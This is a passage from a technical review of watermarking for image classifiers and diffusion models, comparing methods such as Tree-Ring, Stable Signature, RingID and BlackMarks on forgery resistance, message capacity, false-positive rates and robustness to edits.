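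The operator still wouldn't know the signature or which labels stand for 0 and 1, so they couldn't read the message. But they may not need to read it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that disturbing a single bit is enough to defeat the ownership claim. They argue that the scheme is secure because an attacker who knows the algorithm would have to search too many possibilities to reproduce the key images. The operator of a suspect service doesn't have to search, however, because they can look at the images themselves.

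BlackMarks also has no commitment step. A claimant could show any classifier three pictures, get the labels "dog", "truck" and "dog", let "dog" stand for 1 and "truck" for 0, and claim 101 as their signature. BlackMarks itself derives the two groups of labels from the model's internal scores, so a judge with access to the model could recalculate them. But the claimant could still search for pictures whose labels encode the desired message.

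Wang rates BlackMarks "partial" because its triggers must stay secret, but rates backdoor marks "no" even though their triggers are just as secret. Wang's general objection to triggers is that anyone who discovers one can verify the mark. This doesn't justify different ratings, because every key loses its value when it leaks. If either method deserves the higher rating, it is Adi and colleagues' backdoor method, which at least includes a defence against false claims.

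Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ChainMarks* that all known trigger schemes are open to false ownership claims because nothing authenticates the triggers. The criticism is fair when owners plant triggers without registering them, but it doesn't apply when they follow Adi and colleagues' full protocol.

Their solution takes away most of the claimant's freedom to choose. The owner picks a secret seed $K$ and applies a one-way function $F$, such as a cryptographic hash, again and again:

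$$B_L = F(K), \qquad B_{i-1} = F(B_i).$$

Each $B_i$ is a noise-like trigger image. The owner writes their digital signature as a number with one digit per trigger, and each digit is that trigger's label. For a classifier with eight categories, the number is in base eight.

The owner reveals $B_1$ first, then $B_2$, and so on. Anyone can confirm that $F(B_2)$ gives $B_1$. Nobody can work backwards from $B_1$ to find $B_2$, so the operator of a suspect service who has seen some of the triggers can't predict the next ones. To forge a set of triggers, a cheat needs images that form such a chain and to which the model assigns the right labels. Ordinary optimisation methods can't adjust an image through a one-way function, so the cheat can only try one seed after another.

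Trying seeds is still a threat if the threshold is low. For a ten-category model, a threshold of 28 matches out of 100 is enough to prevent honest mistakes, but a cheat with a copy of the model could test the roughly 2.9 million seeds needed to reach it by luck. Requiring 57 matches would lower each seed's chance of passing to about one in $2 \times 10^{30}$, making the search infeasible.

These figures assume that each answer has a one-in-ten chance of matching. That may not hold for noise images, since a classifier could put most of them in the same category. Choi and colleagues therefore set the threshold by simulation, using the suspect model's answers to random inputs.

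### Forged marks on pictures

*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders can forge Tree-Ring marks without knowing the key. A politician could then dismiss a genuine photograph with a forged mark as AI-made and cite the detector's result as proof. Tree-Ring's p-value doesn't rule out forgery, because it measures only how likely a match is to occur by chance.

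"Partial" would be a fairer entry for Tree-Ring than Wang's "yes", because the ring pattern doesn't prevent forgery and someone who has the model's weights can notice the rings without knowing the pattern.

The underlying weakness is that the rings have nothing to do with what the picture shows. *CSGuard*, by Lai and colleagues, adds a second secret that affects how the model makes the picture. At every step, a diffusion model has an estimate $z$ of the finished latent representation. Partway through generation, CSGuard multiplies the current estimate by a secret matrix $A$ and stores the result as $y$. It then corrects every later estimate so that $Az = y$ continues to hold:

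$$z' = z - A^{\dagger}(Az - y), \qquad A^{\dagger} = A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}.$$

This is the smallest change that satisfies the rule. For example, let $z$ have only two numbers and let $A = (1\ \ 1)$, so that the rule fixes their sum. If $z = (3, 4)$ and $y = 5$, the sum is 2 too high, so the formula subtracts 1 from each number and gives $(2, 3)$. The difference between the two numbers stays the same because the rule fixes only their sum. The real matrix also has fewer rows than the latent representation has numbers, so the rule leaves part of the representation free to vary as the model finishes the picture.

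Taking $y$ from the model's own estimate keeps the corrections small. When Lai and colleagues used random numbers for $y$ instead, the images no longer matched their prompts well and the detector found only about 6% of the genuine watermarks.

To check a picture, the detector runs the model backwards, applying the same kind of correction, and reads the message from the recovered noise. The message is in the format of Gaussian Shading, on which Lai and colleagues built their method. A forger who lacks $A$ can't make a picture that follows the rule, so the detector misreads more of the bits. It read 96.15% of the bits correctly in genuine pictures and 70.26% in forged ones.

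| Method | Genuine pictures accepted | Forged pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 100% | 90.63% |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 100% |
| CSGuard | 100% | 28.12% |

The improvement is large, but the figures are uncertain. All the percentages in this table correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 32. If Lai and colleagues used only 32 forged pictures, 9 of them passed, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 16% and 45%. They also set CSGuard's false-positive rate at one in ten billion and left the other methods at their default settings. A stricter threshold rejects more forgeries with or without a secret matrix, so some of the improvement may come from the threshold.

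Even if the results are taken at face value, the detector accepted more than a quarter of the forgeries. Correcting more of the generation steps cut that share to nearly zero, but at that setting the detector also missed every genuine watermark.

An attacker gained little from knowing the matrix approximately. With matrices up to 96% similar to the real one, between 25% and 37.5% of forgeries passed. Someone who obtains the exact matrix can forge marks in its owner's name. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is weaker against a forger who has the same diffusion model as the company. They add a separate test for such forgeries, but describe it as a remedy after the fact, not a real solution. This is a serious limitation for a company whose service runs on a public model, since every forger can download it.

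Other designs tie the mark to the content of the picture, and *IRIS* (2026) describes several. MetaSeal, for example, calculates a cryptographic signature from the finished image and hides it in that image. A signature moved to a different picture no longer matches what that picture shows. Digital signatures also use separate keys for signing and checking, so a company can publish the checking key without enabling anyone to sign. None of the five methods in Wang's table offers this protection for pictures. A Stable Signature extractor helps a forger who obtains it.

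SafeTR links the mark to the prompt through an external record, which the company has to maintain. *IRIS* derives the link from the picture's visual content during generation and needs no record for each picture. *Reject and Report* (November 2026) aims to combine undetectable marks with evidence of forgery.

Tying a mark to a picture's content makes detection harder in one respect. Tree-Ring's detector looks for the same rings regardless of edits to the picture, but a detector for a content-bound mark must also check whether the picture still shows what it originally showed. It has to accept a newspaper's crop of a genuine AI picture but reject a version in which somebody has replaced the face.

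## How many bits the mark can carry

With Stable Signature, a provider can trace a picture to one of 100,000 customers, but with Tree-Ring it has trouble telling 32 customers apart. Wang nevertheless gives both methods a "yes" for multi-bit capacity, along with every other method except backdoor marks.

Fei and colleagues call a mark zero-bit if the detector can only check for a mark it has been given, and multi-bit if the detector can recover the message without having it beforehand. A company can also identify customers using only zero-bit marks, by giving each customer a different one and testing a suspicious picture for every mark on its list. If the company can reliably distinguish $N$ marks, they are equivalent to a message of $\log_2 N$ bits, so 1,024 marks are equivalent to 10 bits. But the company has to keep the list and search it, and every extra mark adds another chance of a wrong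 match.

### Message length and usable capacity

Message length is the number of bits the owner embeds, but the detector may not recover all of them. If it reads each bit correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it reads a whole 48-bit message correctly in only about 62% of pictures ($0.99^{48} \approx 0.62$).

When Lee and Cho tested Stable Signature on unedited pictures, they read 99.5% of the bits correctly and the whole message in 87.3% of the pictures. If the errors were independent, the second figure would be 79%, so the errors must be concentrated in certain pictures. This fits Fernandez and colleagues' observation that very uniform pictures are harder to watermark.

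An owner can trade length for reliability by using only some of the possible messages, chosen to differ from one another in many places. A few errors then don't turn one valid message into another. Information theory sets a limit on this trade. If the detector misreads a share $p$ of the bits, independently of one another, then $k$ bits can reliably carry at most

$$k\,\big[1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]$$

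bits of information. At an error rate of 8%, which is what Fernandez and colleagues found after a combination of edits, 48 bits can carry about 29. Codes only approach this limit for very long messages, so the practical figure for a 48-bit message is lower still.

METR++, the larger scheme in *METR* (Varlamov, Diatlova and Spirin, 2024), is an extreme case of a long message with much less usable capacity. It puts a 10-bit message in the starting noise and a 48-bit Stable Signature message in the decoder, which the paper counts as 58 bits in total. All 58 bits were recovered from 77.2% of unedited pictures, but from none after blurring or strong JPEG compression.

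Using all those messages is also impractical, because each Stable Signature message needs its own fine-tuned decoder. At a minute each, making $2^{48}$ decoders would take one graphics processor more than 500 million years. In practice, METR++ gives a company 1,024 messages for each decoder it makes. Weight embedding is much less wasteful because the owner reads the message directly from the weights. Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in their main test.

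### Matching 48 bits against a list of customers

A provider that uses Stable Signature doesn't need to read every bit correctly, because it only has to find the customer whose signature comes closest. The threshold of 41 matches keeps it from accusing somebody over an ordinary photograph. If the bits read from an unmarked picture behave like coin tosses, the chance of at most seven disagreements with a given signature is

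$$\frac{\binom{48}{0}+\binom{48}{1}+\cdots+\binom{48}{7}}{2^{48}} = \frac{87{,}825{,}941}{281{,}474{,}976{,}710{,}656}\approx 3.1\times10^{-7}.$$

Lowering the threshold to 40 would raise the risk to 1.7 in a million, above Fernandez and colleagues' limit of one in a million. The risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of customers, so more customers require a higher threshold. Fernandez and colleagues give the thresholds for one customer and for 1,000, and the same formula gives the others.

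| Customers | Matches needed out of 48 | Errors allowed | Chance that an unmarked picture matches anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 7 | 3.1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 44 | 4 | 7.6 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 46 | 2 | 4.2 in 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 47 | 1 | 1.7 in 10 million |

Even a provider that required a perfect match could serve only about 280 million customers at this false-positive rate ($2^{48}$ divided by a million). Distinguishing that many customers takes about 28 bits of the message, and the other 20 bits keep false positives below one in a million.

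Fernandez and colleagues tested how often they could identify the customer who made a picture. They fine-tuned 1,000 decoders, each with a random signature, and made 100 pictures with each. To simulate more customers, they added signatures that had not been used to make any pictures. With 100,000 customers, they identified the right one for 98% of unedited pictures, but for only 40% after cropping each picture to half its area, brightening it and compressing it. These edits leave nearly four of the 48 bits wrong on average, and the threshold for 100,000 customers allows only two.

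Fernandez and colleagues argue that a 40% identification rate could still deter misuse, because someone who makes three such pictures has about an 80% chance of being identified from at least one of them. The 80% figure assumes the three readings succeed or fail independently, which may not be true for a customer who only makes pictures with plain backgrounds. They never identified the wrong customer. The threshold that protects ordinary photographs also makes this unlikely, since another customer's random signature would have to match the reading in at least 46 places.

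In a test on 1.4 million ordinary photographs with ten random signatures, the false-positive rate closely followed the formula, though below one in a million it was slightly lower than predicted. This is reassuring because the extractor's bits aren't perfectly fair even after the whitening correction. The most lopsided bit was 1 for 68% of unmarked pictures, down from 95% before the correction.

Despite this bias, the formula is exact when averaged over signatures, because each bit of a random signature has an even chance of matching whatever the extractor reads from a photograph. A customer's signature could still happen to resemble what the extractor tends to read from ordinary photographs. Fernandez and colleagues report the average over their ten signatures, which could hide one that does worse than the rest.

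### When two customers combine their copies

Customers can work together to try to avoid identification. Fernandez and colleagues averaged the weights of pairs of decoders with different signatures and generated images with the resulting decoders. The extractor still correctly read the bits that the two signatures had in common, but read 0 or 1 at random where they differed.

Two random signatures agree in about 24 of 48 places. Each colluder also matches about half of the 24 disputed bits by chance, for a total of about 36 matches. A provider with 1,000 customers requires 44. If the disputed bits are random, a given colluder reaches 44 in about 0.3% of pictures. The colluders don't need to know anything about the extractor or attack the pictures.

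Colluders who average their models still leave some evidence. A provider with many pictures from the averaged model could look for the bits that never change, which are the ones the colluders share. An innocent customer has only about one chance in 17 million of matching 24 such bits. Fernandez and colleagues suggest improving on random signatures with traitor-tracing codes, which are designed so that the bits a group of colluders cannot alter still point to at least one of them.

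### BlackMarks and its false-positive evidence

BlackMarks also uses a random signature, but the randomness doesn't protect against false positives in the same way, because Chen and colleagues choose the key images to fit the signature.

The method starts with a trained classifier, runs training pictures from every class through it, and averages the model's raw scores for each class. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the classes into two groups with similar scores, one for 0 and one for 1. For example, the animals might end up in the 0 group and the vehicles in the 1 group.

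To write a 0, Chen and colleagues take a picture from the 0 group, such as a dog, and alter its pixels until the model gives a label from the other group, such as "truck". The planned answer remains "dog". To write a 1, they do the same with a vehicle that the model comes to mistake for an animal. They then fine-tune the model for 15 passes through a mixture of altered and ordinary pictures, minimising

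$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_0+\lambda\, d(b,b'),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the usual classification loss and $d(b,b')$ counts the places where the decoded string $b'$ differs from the signature $b$. This second term doesn't penalise the model for calling the dog a cat, since "cat" also stands for 0. After fine-tuning, the marked model should give an animal label for the altered dog, while the original model still says "truck", which decodes as 1.

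Some altered pictures would also get the planned answer from unmarked models, which makes them useless as evidence. Chen and colleagues therefore make ten times as many pictures as they need and fine-tune three variants of the original model without a watermark. They keep a picture only if the marked model gives the planned answer and none of the four unmarked models does. They then draw 20, 30 or 50 of the remaining pictures at random, one for each bit. The owner claims a suspect model only if its answers to all of these pictures decode to the right bits.

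To look for false claims, Chen and colleagues tried the keys on six unmarked models for each of their three test sets. Three of the six had the same design as the marked model but different weights, and three had other designs. These are the numbers of wrong bits with a 50-bit signature:

| Test set | Same design | Other designs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13, 8, 8 | 4, 4, 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 29, 14, 10 | 32, 36, 7 |
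| ImageNet | 23, 19, 22 | **1**, 15, 14 |

No model scored zero, so the owner would have made no false claims. But one unmarked ImageNet model came within a single bit of it. If its answers had been coin tosses, the chance of at most one error would have been

$$\frac{1+50}{2^{50}}\approx 4.5\times10^{-14},$$

or one in 22 trillion. Coin tosses would also have given most of the 18 models between 18 and 32 errors, and 13 of them fall outside that range. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the 50 bits that the false-positive rate is $2^{-50}$.

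The planned answers probably explain the near miss. The planned answer to the altered picture of a dog is "dog", and a good classifier that the alterations don't fool will also answer "dog". An innocent model can thus reproduce much of the signature by classifying pictures correctly. Chen and colleagues' filter removes pictures that models closely related to the original recognise, but it uses no models of other designs. On MNIST and ImageNet, every model of another design made fewer errors than any model of the same design, as one would expect if this explanation is right. The CIFAR-10 results are mixed.

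A longer signature didn't help with the ImageNet model. It got 5 bits wrong out of 20, 3 out of 30 and 1 out of 50. (Chen and colleagues' 30-bit figures for CIFAR-10 can't be used for the same comparison. Five of the six repeat the 20-bit error rates exactly, and none of those five rates corresponds to a whole number of wrong bits out of 30.)

These results don't establish the true false-positive rate. If each bit had a 2% chance of being wrong for a model like the ImageNet one, and the errors were independent, the model would produce a perfect match $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, of the time. One wrong bit is too little evidence for a firm estimate, but it is enough to rule out a rate near one in a quadrillion. Finding no false claims among 18 models doesn't establish the rate either, since a true rate of 15% would produce that result about one time in 20.

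The near miss also means that the owner can't relax the zero-error rule. Tolerating one error would let the owner claim a stolen copy in which the thief's changes had flipped one bit, but it would also have led the owner to claim the innocent ImageNet model. A better procedure would filter the keys against independently trained models of many designs, then measure the error rate on models not used in the filtering. Adi and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing their trigger labels at random, so recognising the picture doesn't help an innocent model match them.

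BlackMarks may also not be multi-bit in Fei and colleagues' sense. The owner makes each key image to suit one bit of a particular signature, so anyone who has the images, their planned labels and the grouping already knows the message. If 1,000 customers each had a copy with a different signature, the owner would have to try up to 1,000 sets of 50 images on a leaked copy. In practice these sets are a list of keys, and a company could do the same with Adi and colleagues' triggers by planting a different set in each customer's copy. Wang's "yes" for BlackMarks and "no" for backdoor marks therefore exaggerate the difference between them.

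Chen and colleagues leave tracing individual customers to future work. They also propose sorting the labels into more than two groups. With $B$ groups, $K$ images would carry $K\log_2 B$ bits, so 50 images and ten groups would give 166 bits. This is again a nominal length, and it depends on unmarked models not giving the planned answers.

### Trigger marks with a readable message

An owner can use triggers to read an unknown message by sending every suspected copy the same questions. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) uses ten triggers, each standing for one bit. If only the second and fifth triggers work, the copy carries the number 0100100000, which the owner can read without knowing whose copy it is. Ten triggers can distinguish 1,024 copies.

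*Hot-Swap MarkBoard* applies the idea to generators as well as classifiers. In the text version, certain strings, such as "##", make the model reply "Yes." In the image version, the owner adds a trigger to a picture, has the model edit the picture, and reads the bits from the result with a secret decoder. For a classifier, the triggers are ten rectangular patches of noise, each at its own fixed position in the picture. The owner tries a trigger on a set of test inputs and reads a 1 if it succeeds often enough, so reading one bit takes several queries.

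The binomial formula for Stable Signature doesn't apply to this kind of mark, because an unmarked model responds to none of the triggers and always reads as ten zeros. A customer number with a single 1 differs from that reading by only one bit, so one error could make the two identical. A number with five 1s is much safer. Any change that disables a trigger also turns a 1 into a 0, which could convert one customer's number into another's. An owner could guard against this by issuing only numbers with the same count of 1s, since losing a trigger would then produce a number that belongs to nobody. With five 1s in each, ten triggers would give 252 customer numbers instead of 1,024. Hong and colleagues' error-correcting code for language models serves a similar purpose.

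A text-to-image model can return a whole message in response to one trigger. Zhao and colleagues planted a QR code in Stable Diffusion, and a phone could scan it to recover a web address that hadn't been supplied in advance. Even the smallest standard QR code holds 72 bits at the strongest level of error correction. Wang's "no" for backdoor marks is therefore correct for Adi and colleagues' classifiers but not for this kind of generator.

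### How many Tree-Ring keys can a company tell apart?

Wen and colleagues didn't claim that Tree-Ring could carry a message. They wrote that it was not yet clear how many keys it could support, and asked whether every user of an online service could have one. Each ring can take any value, so the number of possible keys is unlimited in theory. But the company can only estimate the starting noise, so it can tell two keys apart only if their rings differ by more than the error in that estimate.

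Ci, Yang and colleagues, in *RingID*, measured how often the closest key on the list was the right one. For unedited pictures they found:

| Keys on the list | Equivalent message length | Tree-Ring | RingID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 bits | 79% | 100% |
| 128 | 7 bits | 45% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 11 bits | 20% | 100% |

Lee and Cho got a somewhat better result for Tree-Ring with 2,048 keys, about 30%, using a larger ring pattern. *A Watermark-Conditioned Diffusion Model for IP Protection* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that Tree-Ring traced practically no pictures among 10,000 or more users. On this evidence, Wang's "yes" should be a "no". Tree-Ring is a zero-bit mark with a small number of distinguishable keys, and even with 32 keys (five bits) it fails for a fifth of unedited pictures.

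A method can detect its mark almost perfectly and still confuse the keys. Ci and colleagues trace this to the imaginary half of the pattern, which the software discards. In a simplified calculation, they show that discarding it brings a marked picture about 13% closer to the ring pattern on average, which helps to separate marked pictures from unmarked ones. But this happens whichever rings the company drew, so it doesn't help to tell two customers apart.

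The missing half also makes keys harder to identify, because the detector compares the key with the imaginary half of the transform, where hardly any pattern is left. When Lee and Cho made the detector ignore that half, without changing the pictures, correct identification among 2,048 keys rose from 11% to 42%, averaged over unedited pictures and 11 kinds of edit or attack. Their redesigned rings, which survive in both halves, reached 89%, although that version also has a second key elsewhere in the noise.

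RingID restricts each ring to one of two values, 64 or −64, so that any two keys differ clearly in at least one ring. Eleven rings give $2^{11}=2{,}048$ keys. Ci and colleagues also put the pattern only in the real half, in a symmetric form that the software doesn't damage, and add a key of ordinary random noise in another channel of the starting array. One drawback is that RingID can leave visible traces in pictures. When Ci and colleagues increased capacity by spreading 12 rings over four channels instead of one, average accuracy fell from 74% to 54%.

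With only two values per ring, the company can read each ring's sign as a bit instead of searching a list. Varlamov and colleagues do this in the basic version of METR. With ten rings, they read 99.1% of the bits and 91.0% of the complete messages correctly in unedited pictures. They consider up to 16 rings acceptable, which would allow 65,536 messages, but larger patterns and stronger ring values produced visible flaws.

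Lee and Cho replace the rings with a QR code. They split its 21 by 21 cells into two halves, one for the real part of the transform and one for the imaginary part, and give each cell a block of four entries. A cell's color sets only the signs of its entries, and their sizes come from the original noise. Lee and Cho describe the capacity as up to 72 bits. In their tests, however, they compare the recovered pattern with a list of known codes, and the longest list had 8,192 entries, or 13 bits. Accuracy was still nearly perfect with that list, so the real capacity may be much higher, but they don't report how often the code could be read without a list.

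Min and colleagues supply the user's 48-bit message to the diffusion network as an additional input, without changing the starting noise. They train the network once for all users, with an extractor made in much the same way as Stable Signature's. During the early steps, which settle the composition, the network receives the same blank message for every user. It receives the user's own message only in the later steps. With Stable Diffusion, they traced 96.8% of unedited pictures among 100,000 users and 93.4% among a million. These figures aren't directly comparable with Stable Signature's 98%, because Min and colleagues only require the right user to be the closest match, while Fernandez and colleagues also require the picture to pass the one-in-a-million test.

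The largest key set for starting noise uses no pattern. In one test, Ci and colleagues removed the rings from RingID, kept only the random-noise key, and still identified the right key out of 2,048 for every unedited picture. *Hidden in the Noise* (Arabi, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) uses the whole starting array as a random key. The company numbers its arrays from 1 to 100,000 and generates each one from its number and a secret string, so it doesn't have to store them. To check a picture, it estimates the starting noise and looks for the most similar array.

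This works because random arrays of 16,384 numbers are very unlike one another. On a similarity scale where identical arrays score 1, unrelated arrays average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.008, so the best of 100,000 wrong arrays should reach only about 0.03. The estimate from an unedited picture scored 0.89 on average against the right array, and Arabi and colleagues identified all the unedited pictures they tested. The practical limit is search time, which they reduce by dividing the arrays into as many as 2,048 groups and adding a ring pattern that identifies the group. That leaves about 49 arrays to compare.

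If a company gave each customer only one of these arrays, a customer who repeated a prompt with DDIM sampling would get an identical picture every time. Each customer therefore needs several arrays, and the company needs a record of who has which. If it divided 100,000 arrays equally among 1,000 customers, each customer could get 100 different pictures from a prompt before any repeated.

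## What each method has been tested on, and what the mark survives

A mark can face two kinds of change, because people can edit a picture or alter the model that made it. Take a detector $D$ with a threshold that fixes its false-positive rate. A mark in a picture is robust to an edit $T$, such as cropping, if

$$\Pr\big[D(T(x))=1\big]$$

stays high for marked pictures $x$. A mark in a model with weights $\theta$ is robust to a change $M$, such as further training, if the detector still finds it in $M(\theta)$. Only changes that leave the picture or the model worth having count, since anyone can destroy a mark by painting the picture black.

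A mark used for tracing has to survive edits, because a fact-checker must work with whatever copy is circulating. Proving ownership instead requires a mark that survives changes to the model, because a thief can retrain a stolen copy before putting it online. Edits matter less in an ownership dispute, even for Stable Signature, because the owner can request new pictures from the suspect service.

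Other researchers have since re-tested the two image methods. Hwang, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Watermarks*, rebuilt Tree-Ring for a course project at Carnegie Mellon University. Lee and Cho compared both methods with their own design. Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, tested Tree-Ring with StirMark, a long-established set of watermark tests. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, removed Stable Signature's mark from a model while keeping image quality, which contradicts what Fernandez and colleagues had found.

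| Method | Host model | Data | Changes tried | Adversary in the original tests | Independent re-tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | Stable Diffusion 2 and an ImageNet diffusion model | 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked pictures per run | Six edits to pictures | Makes everyday edits, without the model's weights | Hwang and colleagues; Lee and Cho; Yeh and colleagues |
| Stable Signature | Text-to-image latent diffusion model | Pictures from MS-COCO prompts | Edits to pictures, changes to the decoder | Ranges from everyday edits to an attacker with the extractor | Lee and Cho (pictures); Hu and colleagues (model) |
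| Weight embedding | Image classifier | Mainly CIFAR-10 | Further training, pruning | Alters weights without the secret matrix | None found on generators |
| Backdoor marks | Image classifiers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | Further training | Retrains without the triggers | None found on generators |
| BlackMarks | Image classifiers | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Further training | Retrains without the key images | None found on generators |

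### Retrained and pruned classifiers

Uchida and colleagues could still read their whole message after pruning 65% of the classifier's parameters (setting them to zero). Developers usually prune the smallest weights first, and if the weights roughly follow a normal distribution, the smallest 65% account for only about 17% of the sum of the squared weights. Each message bit depends on the sign of a sum over hundreds of averaged weights, and the large ones dominate that sum.

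Chen and colleagues found no bit errors in BlackMarks after fine-tuning, so the mark still met their zero-error rule. Adi and colleagues retrained their marked classifiers in several ways, changing only the last layer in some tests and every layer in others. Triggers planted from the start of training survived better than triggers added to a finished model.

These results are not direct evidence about current image or language generators. A classifier for small photographs chooses among ten or a hundred labels, and people who fine-tune it usually want the same kind of output as before. People fine-tune an image generator to change how it draws, and they may replace whole parts of it. We can't infer from a CIFAR-10 network how many of a diffusion model's weights someone could prune before a message embedded in them became unreadable.

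Later researchers have put similar marks into generators, but Zhao and colleagues' QR code, Ong and colleagues' logo and sign-based weight mark, and the triggers of *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* all differ from the three classifier methods in how the owner embeds and reads them. A good result for one of them would show that a trigger or a weight mark can survive in a generator, but not that the method from 2017, 2018 or 2019 would. For language models, Hong and colleagues warn that secret pairs of prompts and replies are fragile.

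### Tree-Ring's own tests

Wen and colleagues tested Tree-Ring on the kind of model it was meant for. They mainly report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector ranks a random marked picture above a random unmarked one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On Stable Diffusion they got these results for their three patterns:

| Edit | Rings | Independent random values | Zeros |
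|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Rotation by 75° | 0.935 | 0.486 | 0.994 |
| JPEG compression, quality 25 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Random crop, then rescaling | 0.961 | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Blur | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| Added noise | 0.944 | 0.972 | 0.877 |
| Brightness change | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.907 |
| Average AUC | 0.975 | 0.918 | 0.963 |
| Average share caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 69.4% | 70.2% | 71.5% |

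The detector's AUC on ring-marked pictures was 0.975, but it caught only 69% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. The AUC averages over every threshold, including ones that would flag a third of all real photographs. Rings have the highest AUC of the patterns but the lowest share caught, although the differences in the last row are too small to mean much.

Both averages include the unedited pictures, all of which the detector caught. Without them, the average across the six edits is 64% on Stable Diffusion, and the ImageNet model's average drops from 60% to 54%. The Stable Diffusion result was still the best in its comparison, where three older watermarks averaged between 9% and 45%.

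Within these limits, the detector was quite tolerant of unknown settings. Wen and colleagues varied how closely the model followed the prompt, a setting the detector has no access to, and the mark remained detectable even at the most extreme value. A larger ring pattern survived edits better but reduced image quality somewhat.

The adversary in these tests, though, only applies edits from a fixed list. A large platform would also need a false-positive rate well below 1%, so it would catch fewer marked pictures.

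### The rotation gap

Hwang and colleagues generated 5,000 marked and 5,000 unmarked pictures, using the same ring radius and prompt setting as the original study. Their results matched the original's on unedited pictures and were close on blurred ones, with an AUC of 0.965 against the original's 0.999. On pictures rotated by 75°, their AUC was 0.463, slightly worse than guessing, against 0.935 in the original.

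Hwang and colleagues suggest that rotating a picture doesn't simply rotate its latent representation, so the recovered rings no longer look like the key. That may well be true, but it would have affected Wen and colleagues' results too. Hwang and colleagues also tried putting the pattern in other channels and using two versions of Stable Diffusion and two sampling procedures, but the problem remained.

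An obvious suspect is the implementation fault that RingID corrected, in which the software discards the imaginary half of the ring pattern. It turns out to have helped Tree-Ring pass the rotation test. The loss halves the variance of each entry in the ring region, because it amounts to averaging two unrelated numbers. If the detector compares such an entry with a reference value of ordinary variance, the expected distance shrinks by a factor of

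$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac12+1}{1+1}}=\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\approx 0.87,$$

even if the two have nothing else in common. A marked picture therefore looks closer to the key partly because its ring region is unusually quiet, and it stays quiet when somebody rotates the picture.

In a control experiment reported in *Supplementary Material for "RingID"*, Ci, Yang and colleagues gave the unmarked pictures the same shift, so that it could no longer help the detector. The AUC fell from 0.935 to 0.728 on rotated pictures and from 0.961 to 0.746 on cropped ones, but hardly changed under blur and JPEG compression. They then replaced the ring pattern with fresh random noise for each picture, again discarding the imaginary part. By measuring only how quiet the region was, they reached an AUC of 0.908 on rotated pictures. So most of Tree-Ring's apparent resistance to rotation could have come from an accident in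 the code.

Tests of identifying the key, where the accident doesn't help, suggest the same thing. Ci and colleagues picked the right key out of 32 for 2% of rotated pictures, compared with the 3% expected from guessing.

They trace the weakness to several details of the design:

- The ring pattern concentrates its energy in the corners of the noise array, which rotation cuts off.
- Discarding the imaginary part spoils the rings' symmetry.
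- The rings are jagged on a grid of only 64 by 64 entries.
- Their centre is one position away from the centre of the Fourier transform.

RingID moves the energy to the middle of the array, keeps the pattern intact and draws rounder rings. With all its improvements, it identified the right key out of 2,048 for 86% of rotated pictures. This fell to 0% without the move to the middle, 1% without the intact pattern and 62% without the rounder rings.

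None of these faults explains a score of 0.463. Hwang and colleagues also had to start from real-valued noise, so their ring pattern should have benefited from the same accident, and Ci and colleagues measured 0.728 even without that benefit. The reproduction may have used independent random values instead of rings by mistake. Those values have no rotational symmetry, and Wen and colleagues got a similar score, 0.486, with them. The mistake would also explain why the reproduction matched the original on unedited and blurred pictures but failed on rotation. Hwang and colleagues describe only a "circular key", which could mean either pattern, since both fill a circular region. This explanation is a guess, and nobody seems to have confirmed it.

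The StirMark test by Yeh and colleagues is a better guide, with 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked pictures and a range of angles:

| Rotation | Tree-Ring, AUC | Tree-Ring, caught at 1% false positives | RingID, caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
| 5° | 0.958 | 55.0% | 60.5% |
| 10° | 0.897 | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| 45° | 0.874 | 19.2% | 0.2% |
| 90° | 0.999 | 99.5% | 100% |

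Tree-Ring's AUC values are much closer to the original 0.935 than to 0.463, so the reproduction looks like the outlier. But even with an AUC of 0.874, the detector catches fewer than one picture in five. Yeh and colleagues write that Tree-Ring isn't vulnerable to rotation, which seems to conflict with their own table.

The recovery at 90° fits the explanation about corners. A 45° turn pushes the corners of a square picture outside the frame. A quarter turn maps the square exactly onto itself, so nothing is cut off and the software doesn't have to estimate values between the original pixels.

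Ci and colleagues reported a perfect AUC for RingID after a 75° rotation, but in the StirMark test it nearly always failed at 10° and 45°. The two tests used different angles and software, and it is not clear which difference matters. Until the discrepancy is explained, RingID's robustness to rotation shouldn't be considered established.

### Cropping and compression

Tree-Ring survived a 5% crop in every picture that Yeh and colleagues tried. After a 10% crop, they detected it in only 11%. Ci and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this sudden drop. Enlarging a cropped picture to its original size shrinks its Fourier transform by the same factor. If the crop removes a tenth of the width, a ring at radius 10 moves to about radius 9, where the detector compares it with the unrelated value of a different ring. After a 5% crop, the ring would move only to about radius 9.5.

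This can't be the full explanation, since the detector caught more after a 25% crop (33%) than after a 10% crop. It caught 5% when half the picture was removed. Small changes of shape mostly had little effect on detection, but stretching one side by 20% could cut it to 26%.

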